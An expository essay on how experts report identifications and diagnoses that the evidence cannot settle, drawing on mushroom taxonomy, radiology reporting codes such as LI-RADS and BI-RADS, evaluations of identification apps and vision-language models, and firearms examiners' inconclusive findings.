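Specialists can also wrongly think the evidence is sufficient. Else Vellinga, a mushroom taxonomist, gives an example in MykoWeb's *Mushroom Names Are Not Always What They Seem*. Five public surveys at Point Reyes in California found 500 species, and the organizers photographed and dried every specimen. Vellinga and her colleagues then compared DNA from some of the common species with sequences from elsewhere. Five of the ten most frequently collected species had the wrong name. The mushrooms everyone had called *Pluteus cervinus* belonged to three species, none of which had a name yet. Vellinga writes that neither descriptions nor photographs would have been enough to discover this.

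*Pluteus cervinus* is a species complex, a group of species so similar that people have treated them as one. *Galerina marginata* belongs to another. Landry and colleagues used DNA to check museum specimens that mycologists had identified by their form, including microscopic features. The mycologists had usually placed members of the deadly *G. marginata* complex correctly, but their species names were much less consistent. Collections that were identical or nearly identical in one region of their DNA appeared under seven names, most often *G. marginata*.

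A few of the errors were ordinary misreadings. Three specimens under other names turned out to belong to *G. venenata*, a species in the complex. When the researchers looked again, most of the spore-bearing cells had four spores, as in *G. venenata*, rather than the two expected under the original names. The specimens already contained the evidence needed to identify them, so "cannot be determined" would have been wrong.

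For some specimens, more data won't produce a species name until taxonomists agree on what the species are. Taxonomists fix the meaning of a species name by attaching it to a type specimen, and no type specimen of *G. marginata* is available. The boundaries between *Galerina* species are uncertain too. Landry and colleagues used software that divides DNA sequences into likely species, given an assumption about how much variation to expect within a species. The software divided the collections into 71 species under the strictest assumption they tried and put them all into one under the loosest.

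ITS also has known limits. *Unambiguous identification of fungi* (Lücking, Aime and colleagues, 2020) reports that ITS could not distinguish 6% to 17% of the yeast and filamentous fungal species in recent datasets. It cites another study in which ITS was not enough to identify 25% of the fungi that cause disease in people and animals. Laboratories can often add a second marker, such as the genes *TEF1* or *RPB2*, so the correct verdict may be only that ITS alone does not identify the species.

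A clean sequence is also of little use without reliable sequences to compare it with. Lücking and colleagues estimate that databases hold sequences for about 45,000 named fungal species, roughly 30% of those known. In *Taxonomic Reliability of DNA Sequences in Public Sequence Databases*, Nilsson, Ryberg and colleagues (2006) estimated that about 20% of the fungal entries they studied might carry an incorrect species name. Lücking and colleagues conclude that a knowledgeable mycologist without DNA data may identify a species more accurately than an inexperienced person with it.

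### How mycologists report the result

The usual report stops at the most specific name that the evidence supports. This may be a genus, or a complex, as in "*G. marginata* s.l.", where "s.l." stands for *sensu lato*, "in the broad sense". Taxonomists also have a set of signs for incomplete identifications, called open nomenclature:

- "*Galerina* sp." means a species of *Galerina*, without saying which.
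- "*Galerina* cf. *marginata*" means that the specimen resembles *G. marginata* and needs comparison with it before anyone can be sure. The "cf." is short for the Latin *confer*, "compare".
- "*Galerina* aff. *vittiformis*" means that the specimen is close to *G. vittiformis* but probably a different species. The "aff." is short for *affinis*, "related". Landry and colleagues use it, with numbers, for four groups that have no agreed names.

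Usage varies between authors, and "sp." in particular does not show why the identification stopped. A beginner who can't use the key and a specialist with a rotten specimen may both write "*Galerina* sp." Readers therefore can't distinguish low confidence from a question the evidence can't settle, unless the writer adds a note such as "no spores available".

iNaturalist has a procedure that preserves it. Users can vote on whether anyone could still confirm or improve the community's identification of a record, given the evidence posted. Voting that the identification is already as good as it can be amounts to a "cannot be determined" verdict on any more specific name. If that view prevails, a record identified only to genus can reach "Research Grade", a status that usually requires a species. The voters can of course be wrong, since they may not know about a feature that would settle the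 species.

A name broader than the species is still a partial answer. Lücking and colleagues call an identification accurate if it separates a true chanterelle from the false chanterelle, which belongs to a different order of fungi, and precise if it determines which of several closely related true chanterelles the specimen is. They consider accuracy indispensable, but the precision needed depends on the purpose. For a poisoning, identifying the species complex may be precise enough. All 24 specimens of the *G. marginata* complex that Landry and colleagues tested contained amatoxins, the poisons also found in the death cap, so a doctor need not wait for taxonomists to agree on the species.

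An identifier can also over-abstain, which means declining to answer a question that the evidence settles. Some DNA software finds the closest reference sequences and returns the most specific group they all share. If the best matches are different species of one genus, it returns the genus. Lücking and colleagues describe a bracket fungus from Vietnam for which this method would return only the phylum Basidiomycota, which includes most familiar mushrooms, although the data were good enough to identify it as the species *Trametes menziesii*.

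### Acting without a name

A mycologist can advise against eating a specimen without naming it. If the plausible candidates are the woodtuft and the poisonous funeral bell, the specimen shouldn't be eaten. More generally, Smith writes that it may be possible to say whether a fungus is poisonous even when it cannot be definitively identified.

A mushroom is not safe just because no one has established that it is deadly. Landry and colleagues advise presuming that *G. badipes*, a species just outside the complex, is toxic if someone has eaten it. They found no amatoxins in their one sample, but other researchers had reported them in the species. Signs of psilocybin do not show that a mushroom is safe either. *The “dark magic mushroom” co-produces amatoxins and psilocybin* identifies a species, *Galerina indica*, that makes both.

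Caution about naming a mushroom is riskier after someone has eaten it. *Digital imaging* (2003) notes that doctors usually decide on treatment without a firm identification and tend to treat more aggressively than necessary. But serious symptoms of amatoxin poisoning may take two to four days to appear. Spores and cystidia can survive cooking and digestion, so a microscopist can look for them in the leftovers or the patient's stomach contents. Landry and colleagues think that finding brown, roughened spores and bottle-shaped cystidia like those of the deadly complex is enough to justify medical action, even though some harmless species have them too.

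### How accurate apps and experts are on photographs

*A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (2023) tested three apps on pictures of 78 specimens sent to a poisons center and a botanic garden in Victoria, Australia, in 2020 and 2021. Three researchers tested each app independently, and an expert mycologist confirmed the identifications.

| App | All specimens correct | Poisonous specimens correct | Death caps correct |
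|---|---|---|---|
| Picture Mushroom | 49% | 44% | 60% |
| Mushroom Identificator | 35% | 30% | 67% |
| iNaturalist | 35% | 40% | 27% |

The study's 95% confidence interval for Picture Mushroom's overall score runs from 0 to 100%, so the ranking means little. The scores also do not show how many of the photographs contained enough information to name the species. An app would lose a point whether it declined to name a mushroom from a photograph that lacked this information or misidentified one from a good photograph.

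Moens, Van Baelen and colleagues (2022), in *The identification of mushrooms from pictures by mycologists*, a study at the Belgian Poison Centre, ran an online identification tool on pictures of 162 mushrooms from poisoning calls, 63 of them toxic. They counted an identification as reliable only if the tool gave a certainty of at least 66.7%. With the original pictures, only 13 mushrooms met this threshold, and the tool was right about 10 of them. After the researchers resized the pictures to suit the tool, 51 met it.

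Resizing added no evidence about the mushrooms, yet the tool became confident about almost four times as many. If its confidence had been well calibrated, at least 34 of those 51 identifications should have been right. The published total is 27 correct, although the separate figures for toxic and non-toxic mushrooms add up to 33. The threshold made the tool decline often, but among the 18 toxic mushrooms that passed, the tool still identified 8 as non-toxic or edible species.

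Some plant apps use a similar threshold. According to *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys*, Flora Incognita gives no suggestion if its best score is below 0.2, and more than one if it is between 0.2 and 0.7. As with Chow's rule, this indicates the program's low confidence.

Neither mushroom study measured how accurate experts are on photographs, because both used a mycologist's identification as the correct answer. In the Belgian study the mycologist worked from the same pictures as the tool, so if the mycologist was wrong and the tool was right, the tool would be marked wrong. The DNA check by Landry and colleagues is better evidence about expertise, but those mycologists had specimens and microscopes.

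People use apps to decide which mushrooms to eat. French poison specialists reported a jump in mushroom poisonings in autumn 2026 and suspect that AI identification is to blame (Yang, 2026, *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning*). *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, a clinical review, warns that false reassurance from an app may delay a visit to the doctor.

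### Classifiers that can answer "unknown"

Researchers have given fungus classifiers ways to avoid naming a familiar species. FungiCLEF is a series of contests in recognizing fungi from photographs and other records. Judging by the official overviews cited in *Fine-Grained Classification for Poisonous Fungi Identification with Transfer Learning* (2024), the 2022 contest was an open-set problem, meaning that some test images showed species absent from training. In the 2023 and 2024 contests, errors no longer all counted equally.

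*FungiTastic* (2024), a set of tests based on the Atlas of Danish Fungi, has one scoring rule that penalizes mistaking a poisonous species for an edible one much more than the reverse. Another gives a higher penalty for failing to notice that an image shows a species that wasn't in the training data. Both rules reward useful caution, but the second tests only novelty rejection, which is recognizing that a species is new to the model. It doesn't cover a photograph from above that could show either a woodtuft or a funeral bell, if the model was trained on both.

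Entrants in the 2025 contest submitted a ranked list of species, according to *Improving Fungi Prototype Representations for Few-Shot Classification* (2025). A list can include two lookalike species, which is more informative than a single guess. But a ranking alone doesn't show whether the first candidate is much more likely than the second or whether a better photograph would help.

An identification can also stop at a genus or family, and *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) offers a way to score such answers. The method places a model's free-text answer on the tree of life and compares it with the true species. The model LLaVA's answer of "parrot" for a red-masked parakeet was correct but coarse, while another model's "sparrow" for a meadow pipit was coarse and wrong. Such scoring can reward a model for stopping at the right level, and developers can also train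 models to give coarser answers. But "parrot" gets the same score whether the photograph was too poor to show the species or the model couldn't recognize it.

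## How radiologists report that images cannot answer the question

A mycologist who writes "*Galerina* sp." does not say why the identification stopped at the genus. For some kinds of scan, radiologists have formal codes that record why the images could not answer the doctor's question. These codes reflect the radiologist's judgments about whether the images are good enough to answer the question and what they show.

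Images can be inadequate for several reasons. The patient may blur them by moving or breathing during the scan. Many scans use contrast, a liquid injected into a vein to make blood vessels and some tumors stand out, and the scanner may record images too early or too late to catch it. The examination may be missing a view or, in MRI, a sequence, which is one of the several types of image taken. Without an earlier image, a radiologist can't tell whether a lump has grown.

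Good images can also fail to settle the diagnosis, because different diseases can look alike. A patch on a chest X-ray may be an infection or a partly collapsed area of lung, and a sharper image might not show which.

### Two codes for an unclear spot in the liver

The American College of Radiology (ACR) publishes LI-RADS, a system for reporting liver scans of people at high risk of hepatocellular carcinoma (HCC), a liver cancer. Radiologists look at images from several phases after the contrast injection. An HCC often brightens more than the surrounding liver in the arterial phase, when contrast first arrives, and then looks darker than the liver in a later phase, a change called washout. Both are "major features", along with size, growth and a visible capsule. The diagnostic table in ACR's *CT/MRI LI-RADS v2018 Core* (2018) converts these features into a category. The full scale runs from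 LR-1 (definitely benign) to LR-5 (definitely HCC).

Two codes cover unclear cases. *LI-RADS Diagnostic Categories* (Sirlin, Chernyak and colleagues, 2018) defines LR-NC, "noncategorizable", as a spot that "cannot be meaningfully categorized because image omission or degradation prevents assessment" of at least one major feature. This must also leave a range of possible categories, from ones where cancer is unlikely (LR-1 or LR-2) to ones where it is likely. Radiologists should not use LR-NC if the necessary images were of acceptable quality and the spot merely looks unusual. LR-3 means that "nonmalignant & malignant entities each have moderate probability".

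If breathing has blurred every phase, so that a spot could be a harmless variation in blood flow or an HCC, the radiologist assigns LR-NC. If the images are sharp and show a 15-millimeter spot that brightens in the arterial phase but has no other major feature, the category is LR-3.

LR-NC and LR-3 lead to different actions. For LR-NC, *Management* (Mitchell, Chernyak and colleagues, 2018) suggests repeating the scan, usually within three months, if staff can fix the technical problem. It suggests another type of scan or contrast agent if that is more likely to help, and a discussion among the specialists if no other imaging is appropriate. The radiologist must also name the technical cause in the report and suggest what to do next. For LR-3, the usual suggestion is another scan in three to six months to see whether the spot has changed.

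In studies of earlier LI-RADS versions, about 38% of LR-3 spots were HCC, but Sirlin and colleagues warn that such figures may be too high because they come from spots that doctors chose to sample. Only 3% to 11% of untreated LR-3 spots progressed to LR-5 or, rarely, to another malignant category within a year.

In practice the two codes overlap. Radiologists who can't decide between LR-2 and LR-3, or between LR-3 and LR-4, must choose LR-3, so LR-3 also includes cases that a better reader might have been sure about. It can also include spots that were poorly imaged. For example, by the diagnostic table, a 15-millimeter spot with clear washout but an unreadable arterial phase is LR-5 if it brightened in that phase and LR-3 if it didn't. The literal definition of LR-NC excludes this spot, because neither LR-3 nor LR-5 is a category where cancer is unlikely. ACR also tells radiologists to treat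 a major feature as absent if they are unsure about it, which makes the spot LR-3.

LR-3 also depends on the type of scan. Sirlin and colleagues show a 17-millimeter spot that was LR-3 on MRI and LR-5 on a CT scan taken within three weeks of the MRI. When the same spots were scanned both ways, the categories disagreed in 36% to 71% of cases. LR-3 therefore means that these particular images don't settle the question, even though they are good.

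Radiologists can give a partial answer with another code, LR-M. About 93% of LR-M spots are malignant but only about 36% are HCC, so the images nearly settle whether the patient has cancer, but not which cancer it is. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that radiologists write in such cases that the distinction "cannot be determined with imaging alone", and that doctors may consider a biopsy if knowing the answer would help the patient.

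### "Incomplete" mammograms and suspicious ones

BI-RADS, the ACR's system for breast imaging, distinguishes unfinished examinations from uncertain findings. The table combines the mammography categories from the ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) with the two LI-RADS codes.

| Code | Likelihood of cancer | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| LR-NC: not categorizable | No figure | Repeat or alternative imaging within 3 months |
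| LR-3: intermediate probability | About 40% (may be inflated) | Repeat or alternative imaging in 3–6 months |
| BI-RADS 0, "Need Additional Imaging Evaluation" | Not applicable | Recall the patient for more images |
| BI-RADS 0, "Need Prior Mammograms for Comparison" | Not applicable | Obtain the earlier mammograms |
| BI-RADS 3: probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Follow-up at 6 months, or continued surveillance |
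| BI-RADS 4: suspicious | 2% to below 95% | Take a tissue sample |
| BI-RADS 5: highly suggestive of malignancy | 95% or more | Take a tissue sample |

Categories 1 and 2 mean essentially no likelihood of cancer, and category 6 is for cancers that a biopsy has already proved.

A finding with a 50% chance of being cancer is as uncertain as possible, but it belongs in category 4, not category 0, because the radiologist has finished with the mammograms and the next evidence has to come from a tissue sample. The thresholds also reflect how harmful each kind of mistake is, as in Chow's rule. A 3% chance of cancer is enough for a biopsy because missing a cancer is much worse than sampling a harmless lump.

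Category 0 is broader than LR-NC because it can apply even when the images have no technical flaws. For example, a mammogram may show a dense area in only one view, which is often just overlapping normal tissue, and the radiologist can recall the patient for more views.

The two versions of category 0 are recent. The previous edition had a single category for patients who needed more imaging "and/or" their earlier images. According to ACR (2025), the new manual separates them to reflect changes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made to its mammography rules in 2024. Sometimes a radiologist needs only old images from another clinic, as an ACR representative explained in Radiology Business' *ACR outlines key changes in the new BI-RADS guidelines*. The patient has to come back only if the radiologist needs new images. The FDA requires the words of the category in every mammography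 report but not the number, as ACR's *Mammography FAQ* (2024) explains, so anyone who reads the report can see which kind of evidence is missing.

### A scan for a lung clot that motion has spoiled

A pulmonary embolism is a clot lodged in the arteries of the lungs. If a clinical checklist and a blood test can't rule one out, doctors usually order a CT scan with contrast. On the scan, a clot appears as a gap in an otherwise bright artery.

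Patients who need this scan are often too breathless to hold still for it. *Optimal approach to performing and reporting computed tomography angiography* (Klok, Barco and colleagues, 2025) recommends that these patients breathe shallowly instead of holding their breath, and notes that some scanners can cover the whole chest in under a second. Poor contrast is the other common problem. In pregnancy, for example, a larger blood volume dilutes the contrast, and a poorly filled artery can appear to contain a clot or hide a real one.

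AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, described a study in which radiologists most often blamed motion for indeterminate scans (74%), followed by poor contrast (40%), and some scans had both faults. Newer scanners may not have solved the problem. *EANM guideline for ventilation/perfusion single-photon emission computed tomography (SPECT)* cites research in which about 10% of scans were inconclusive, whether the machine had 4 rows of detectors or 64.

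Suppose a patient has a 20% probability of an embolism before the scan. On the scan, breathing has blurred the arteries in the lower half of both lungs, and the arteries in the upper half are clear and contain no clot. Assume that if there is an embolism, there was a 50% chance that it would lie entirely in the blurred part, and that the radiologist would have seen any clot in the clear part. The probability of an embolism after the scan is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.80), or about 11%. If doctors stop testing only when the probability is below 2%, the scan has not settled the question.

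If one of the clear arteries had contained a clot, the same scan would have settled the question despite the blur. Poor images can therefore be enough to show that a disease is present but not enough to rule it out, so a radiologist can't always judge whether they are adequate before looking for the disease.

A useful report on this patient would state that the upper arteries contain no clot, that breathing motion makes the lower ones unreadable, and that the scan therefore does not rule out an embolism there. It would also suggest a next test, such as another CT scan, an ultrasound of the legs to look for clots, or a ventilation-perfusion scan, which compares which parts of the lungs air and blood reach.

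In *Auto-Detection of Motion Artifacts on CT Pulmonary Angiograms*, researchers counted motion as substantial only if it affected at least half of each lung and limited the assessment. They describe smaller artifacts as extremely common and don't think these artifacts should lead to repeat imaging.

Numerical measures of image quality don't settle whether a scan can answer the question either. *An audit of the adequacy of contrast enhancement in CT pulmonary angiograms* cites British guidance that no more than 11% of these scans should have contrast below 210 Hounsfield units, which measure how strongly a material blocks X-rays. Klok and colleagues mention a calculated minimum of 93 units for seeing clots in all but the smallest branches on older scanners, though nobody uses it as a limit in routine practice. A scan at 150 units would fall below the British threshold but might still show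 a large clot plainly.

Radiologists seem to be more lenient than objective measures of image quality. In *Rate of Nondiagnostic Computerized Tomography Pulmonary Angiograms*, 43% of scans of pregnant or recently pregnant patients failed an objective quality test, but radiologists described only 33% as limited. For other patients, the figures were 27% and 10%. Radiologists may have failed to mention some real limitations, or some scans that failed the test may have been good enough to answer the question.

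### Stating a limitation and hedging

A radiologist could also have summed up the blurred scan as "no definite embolism". That phrase is a hedge because it weakens the conclusion without giving a reason, and a cautious radiologist might write it about a sharp scan too. A radiologist who states a limitation names the fault in the scan, the part of the question it affects and, ideally, the remedy, so another radiologist can check the limitation against the images.

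Words like "may" are not always hedges in this sense. If good images fit two diseases equally well, "this may be infection or inflammation" describes them accurately. A report can also include both a limitation and a definite result. Under BI-RADS, radiologists record when a patient's breasts are extremely dense, which makes mammography less sensitive, but the final assessment in the same report can still be "negative".

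Researchers have found it easier to count cautious words than to judge whether the images justified them. In *Between Always and Never*, Callen, Dupont and colleagues (2020) used a program to search the concluding sections of 642,569 reports for a list of uncertainty terms. The reports came from 171 radiologists at one US center from 2011 to 2015. The program found at least one term in 33.8% of them, with rates ranging from 29.5% for general radiologists' reports to 55.0% for chest reports. It agreed 91% and 84% of the time with two radiologists who judged samples of the reports without knowing how the program worked.

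Individual radiologists used the terms in 20% to 55% of their reports, and the variation persisted within specialties. Callen and colleagues found no significant correlation between use of the terms and years of experience, which is some evidence against inexperience as the main cause. But that analysis covered only 20 radiologists, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

The list of terms includes "incompletely imaged" and "too small to" as well as "may", "likely" and "no definite", so a report that precisely identifies a missing view counts the same as a vague one. The study shows that radiologists differ greatly in how they write, but not which of them write too cautiously. Callen and colleagues left out breast imaging because it already had a standard vocabulary.

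Radiologists sometimes hedge because they were told too little about the patient. Pritesh Patel of the University of Chicago and colleagues analyzed more than 44,000 anonymized reports and found more hedging when the referring doctor had given no meaningful reason for the exam, according to AuntMinnie's conference summary, which gives no effect size. The finding makes sense because a patient's symptoms are evidence too. A patch on a lung could be several things, but it is more likely to be pneumonia if the patient has a sudden fever and cough. In such cases the better remedy is a fuller request from the doctor, and Patel suggested software that would compile the patient's history from medical records.

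### Reasons to hedge

*Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology to Convey Diagnostic Certainty* argues that hedging does not protect radiologists from lawsuits, because ambiguous reports have more often led to mismanagement and delayed care. Callen and colleagues point out that failing to communicate real uncertainty can also lead to poor care and litigation. Radiologists who expect to defend a report in court therefore have a reason to state its limitations precisely, though one who is worried about missing a cancer may still feel safer writing "cannot exclude cancer", which at least does not deny that there is one. People often assume that radiologists hedge for legal protection, but the evidence for this is limited, since Callen and colleagues add that nobody had studied how aversion to risk affects individual radiologists' reports.

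Referring doctors prefer certain, unambiguous reports, which puts pressure on radiologists to sound sure. This could discourage needless hedging, but it could also discourage them from admitting that a scan failed.

Vague wording is a problem even when the doubt is justified, because radiologists and referring doctors interpret it differently. *Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology to Convey Diagnostic Certainty* examined 5,598 abdominal reports from one hospital, of which 2,071 contained a phrase expressing a degree of certainty. Radiologists and referring doctors largely agreed on the meaning of three phrases, "diagnostic of", "represents" and "unlikely", but only 119 of the 2,071 reports used one of them. The most common phrase was "likely", which readers interpret differently.

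### What doctors do with an uncertain report

*Physician Perspectives on Diagnostic Uncertainty in Radiographic Imaging Reports for Pulmonary Embolism* (Westafer, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 25 emergency physicians and 17 hospital physicians in the United States about embolism scans with uncertain results. Most had no organized approach to such results. They often started blood thinners, which they saw as the cautious choice, and left further testing to whoever treated the patient next. Time pressure and local habits discouraged them from repeating the scan.

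Blood thinners can cause serious bleeding, so treating every unresolved case as a probable clot is not obviously cautious. If all patients with an 11% chance of an embolism were treated, about eight in nine would take the drug for a clot they don't have. Treating while waiting for another test is sometimes still the right decision, but that test may never happen.

Many of the physicians liked the idea of standard wording for uncertainty, but most didn't want radiologists to express it as a number in these reports. Many worried that a number would leave them unsure what to do. A figure such as 11% would be more useful to them if their hospital had a rule for what to do above, say, 2%. LI-RADS and BI-RADS roughly provide such a rule, since each code comes with a suggested next step. The interviews can't show how often doctors behave in these ways, because Westafer and colleagues chose participants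 for variety and relied on the participants' own accounts.

For *Diagnostic Uncertainty & Improving Diagnostic Certainty in Radiology*, a task force of academic radiologists (DeSimone, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed selected literature and drew on the views of students, residents and specialists. They recommended work on quality improvement, research, education, the use of AI and standardized reports, and emphasized communicating uncertainty to both clinicians and patients.

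### Image models and inadequate scans

Developers often train medical image models on radiologists' reports of past scans. Software turns each report into labels, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", but "may represent pneumonia" fits neither. Developers can discard such reports, count them as one of the definite answers, or give them a third label, "uncertain". Counting them as definite teaches the model to give a definite answer where the radiologist didn't. The third label records that the radiologist was unsure, but not why, if it covers both blurred images and clear images that fit two diseases. Separate labels, like LR-NC and LR-3, would record the reason, provided the radiologist had stated it.

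Recent tests suggest that several vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are poor at detecting when they have no usable image. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested such models with blank images, unrelated photographs or no image at all, and included "none of the above" among the possible answers. InternVL and Qwen chose that option in 75% to 100% of these cases when asked for a BI-RADS category. Lingshu chose it only for the unrelated photograph, and MedGemma never chose it on the BI-RADS task.

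The models' confidence in "none of the above" was also odd. With no image, a reader should be nearly certain that the question is open, but InternVL's confidence in that answer was close to zero. The researchers interpret this as a fallback rather than a deliberate choice. Qwen's confidence was near 100 in every condition, which is appropriate for a blank image but would be more convincing if it varied with the evidence.

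*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested models on 1,852 questions about 1,499 patients, with the X-rays removed or swapped for others, and found that some models ignored the image. A model that answers from the question alone has no basis for reporting that a scan is unreadable. To find refusals to answer, the researchers searched for phrases such as "cannot determine", "no image" and "i can't". Like the list of terms in radiology reports, this search groups refusals that give a reason with those that don't.

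Models can also give definite but wrong readings of images that do contain the answer. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested five open models on 432 X-rays showing a collapsed lung. Lingshu detected 67% of the cases and MedGemma 38%, but HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL missed every one. These two described the signs of a collapsed lung and then denied, without hedging, that they were present. "Cannot be determined" would also have been wrong for the X-rays that the other models read correctly, but less harmful than a confident "no". The two models' internal states contained information about the collapsed lungs, so the problem was at least partly in how they turned that information into an answer.

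These tests mostly cover small open models, and a missing image is a much easier case than a partly blurred one. In the embolism scan, a model must notice that it can answer for the upper arteries but not the lower ones. Developers can also have a separate program check image quality. *Auto-Detection of Motion Artifacts on CT Pulmonary Angiograms* trained one to find substantial motion. Such a program could alert staff while the patient is still in the scanner, but one that detects only motion would not catch badly timed contrast.

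## Inconclusive findings in forensic comparison

Firearms examiners, like radiologists, have one label for material too poor to examine and another for material they examined without reaching an answer. Researchers have tested hundreds of examiners on comparisons with known answers. These tests show that an "inconclusive" result, though it sounds neutral, carries quite a lot of information about the correct answer.

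### How an examiner compares cartridge cases

A cartridge case is the metal shell that holds the gunpowder, and many pistols eject it after each shot. During firing, steel parts of the gun, such as the firing pin, press marks into the softer metal of the case. An examiner may have one case from a crime scene and several test-fired from a suspect's gun, and must judge whether the same gun fired them all.

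*How to make better forensic decisions* (Albright, 2022) describes three kinds of marks. Class characteristics, such as caliber, are common to a manufacturer or model. Subclass characteristics come from one machine in the factory, such as a lathe, and look similar on every gun with parts from that machine. Individual characteristics are small accidental marks specific to one gun. Subclass marks can mislead an examiner, because two guns with parts from the same lathe may share fine marks that look like individual characteristics.

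The examiner starts with the class characteristics. If the caliber is wrong, the suspect's gun didn't fire the case. If all the class characteristics match, the examiner compares the finer marks under a microscope and picks a result from a scale published by the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE), a professional body. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, give its wording, which amounts to this:

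- **Identification:** the individual marks agree more closely than marks from different guns can, and as closely as marks from one gun do.
- **Inconclusive:** the class characteristics match, but the individual marks don't settle the matter. In type A they agree somewhat, in type C they disagree somewhat, and in type B they do neither, for example because there are too few of them.
- **Elimination:** the class or individual marks disagree significantly.
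- **Unsuitable:** the item is not fit for examination.

The AFTE doesn't say how many marks must agree. Examiners have to judge whether the agreement exceeds the best agreement known between marks from different guns, and Albright notes that this judgment depends on what each examiner has seen before. Two examiners can therefore apply different thresholds to the same marks.

### "Unsuitable" and "inconclusive"

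Albright explains that "unsuitable" means there is too little information to measure, let alone compare. It resembles the radiologists' LR-NC, while "inconclusive" is closer to LR-3. The two findings come at different stages, most clearly in fingerprint examination. In a well-known study that Luby and Kadane reanalyzed, examiners could declare a single crime-scene print to be of "no value" before they had seen the suspect's print, but they could call a pair inconclusive only after comparing the two.

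The boundary is less clear for cartridge cases. An examiner who finds almost no individual marks could reasonably choose either "unsuitable" or type B. Some researchers also merge the labels. Luby and Kadane, for example, count both as failures to reach a definite answer, because they want to know how often examiners reach one.

### What 228 examiners decided

For *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) mailed test kits to 228 examiners in crime laboratories across the United States. They used 14 Beretta and 14 HiPoint pistols that had been in general circulation. Each examiner received four comparisons for each pistol model. Each comparison consisted of three cartridge cases from one gun and a fourth "questioned" case, which came either from that gun (a same-source comparison) or from another (a different-source comparison).

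In many earlier studies, every case had a match in the kit, so examiners could succeed by finding the closest pair. Guyll and colleagues avoided this by using each gun in only one of an examiner's comparisons. They also randomly varied the number of same-source comparisons between three and five, so examiners couldn't work out the last answer by counting.

The examiners made 1,811 decisions, excluding one "unsuitable". The table combines the results for the two pistol models. Its last column gives each result's likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which examiners gave that result in same-source comparisons divided by the rate in different-source comparisons.

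| Decision | Same source (911) | Different source (900) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 851 | 5 | 168 |
| Inconclusive A: some agreement | 38 | 27 | 1.4 |
| Inconclusive B: neither | 19 | 86 | 0.22 |
| Inconclusive C: some disagreement | 1 | 201 | 0.005 |
| Inconclusive, type not stated | 1 | 9 | 0.11 |
| Elimination | 1 | 572 | 0.002 |

Only six of the examiners' 1,429 identifications and eliminations were wrong, and no examiner made more than one of these errors. If we ignore the inconclusive results, examiners identified 99.9% of same-source comparisons (the true-positive rate) and eliminated 99.1% of different-source comparisons (the true-negative rate).

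But 382 of the decisions, or 21.1%, were inconclusive. When these are included in the totals, the true-positive rate falls to 93.4% and the true-negative rate to 63.5%. (These published rates come from repeatedly resampling the data, so they can differ slightly from rates calculated from the raw counts.) Examiners who received two cartridge cases from different guns therefore failed to say so more than a third of the time, usually because they called the comparison inconclusive.

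The inconclusive results also show a difference between the pistols. Berettas typically leave fewer useful marks. When examiners gave definite answers, they did about equally well on both models. But when inconclusives are counted, they identified 99.3% of same-source HiPoint comparisons and only 87.4% of same-source Beretta comparisons.

### What an inconclusive result says about the gun

Examiners gave inconclusive results in 59 of 911 same-source comparisons (6.5%) and 323 of 900 different-source comparisons (35.9%). The likelihood ratio of an inconclusive result is therefore 0.065/0.359, or about 0.18, which means the result was about five and a half times as common when the guns were different.

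We multiply this figure by the odds from before the examination. Suppose a detective thought the suspect's gun was as likely as not to have fired the case. Odds of 1 to 1 become 0.18 to 1, so the probability that it was the suspect's gun falls from 50% to about 15%.

The average combines very different ratios for different pistols. The ratio is about 0.31 for Berettas, which would lower the detective's probability from 50% to 24%, and about 0.02 for HiPoints, which would lower it to 2%. HiPoints leave so many marks that examiners identified 454 of the 457 same-source pairs. If the suspect's HiPoint had fired the case, the examiner would almost certainly have noticed, so not finding enough agreement is strong evidence that another gun fired it. The HiPoint ratio is imprecise, though, because it is based on only three inconclusive findings for same-source pairs.

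The three types of inconclusive differ even more, although Guyll and colleagues pooled them in their analysis. By the raw counts, type C is nearly as strong a sign of different guns as an elimination. Type B sounds balanced but favors different guns by more than four to one. Only type A favors the same gun, and only slightly. A laboratory that reports "inconclusive" without the type discards most of this information.

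If a laboratory requires near-certainty, a 15% probability that the guns were the same is too low for identification and too high for elimination. "Inconclusive" is then a correct finding, but it misleads a juror who takes it to mean that the examination found no evidence either way.

### Why the inconclusives are one-sided

Some examiners never eliminate a gun on the basis of individual marks. In the study by Guyll and colleagues, 18% of the examiners made no eliminations. They identified every same-source comparison and called every different-source one inconclusive. They had evidently told the two kinds apart perfectly, so their "inconclusive" was in effect an elimination.

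This practice exists because one gun can leave different marks after wear, deliberate alteration or a change of ammunition. Examiners assume that each gun's marks are unique, so enough agreement implies a single gun, but disagreement does not imply different guns. Some laboratories therefore prohibit eliminations based on individual marks. According to Luby and Kadane, the FBI allows them only if the examiner has access to a physical firearm of the same make and model.

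That policy might be prudent, but it changes what "inconclusive" means. The AFTE defines type C as disagreement that is insufficient for elimination, which implies that more disagreement could be sufficient. An examiner who is never allowed to eliminate is reporting a laboratory rule as if it were a limit of the evidence.

These examiners account for only part of the imbalance. They would have received about 160 of the 900 different-source comparisons, roughly half the number of inconclusives (323). Leaving them out would raise the likelihood ratio to about 0.36, so inconclusives from the other examiners would still favor different guns by nearly three to one. Guyll and colleagues suggest that disagreement may also be harder to perceive than agreement.

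Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2020), in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, compared several earlier studies and found stark differences between regions with different norms for training and reporting. CSAFE, a US research center for forensic statistics, sees the European and British studies as some evidence that the bias can be solved.

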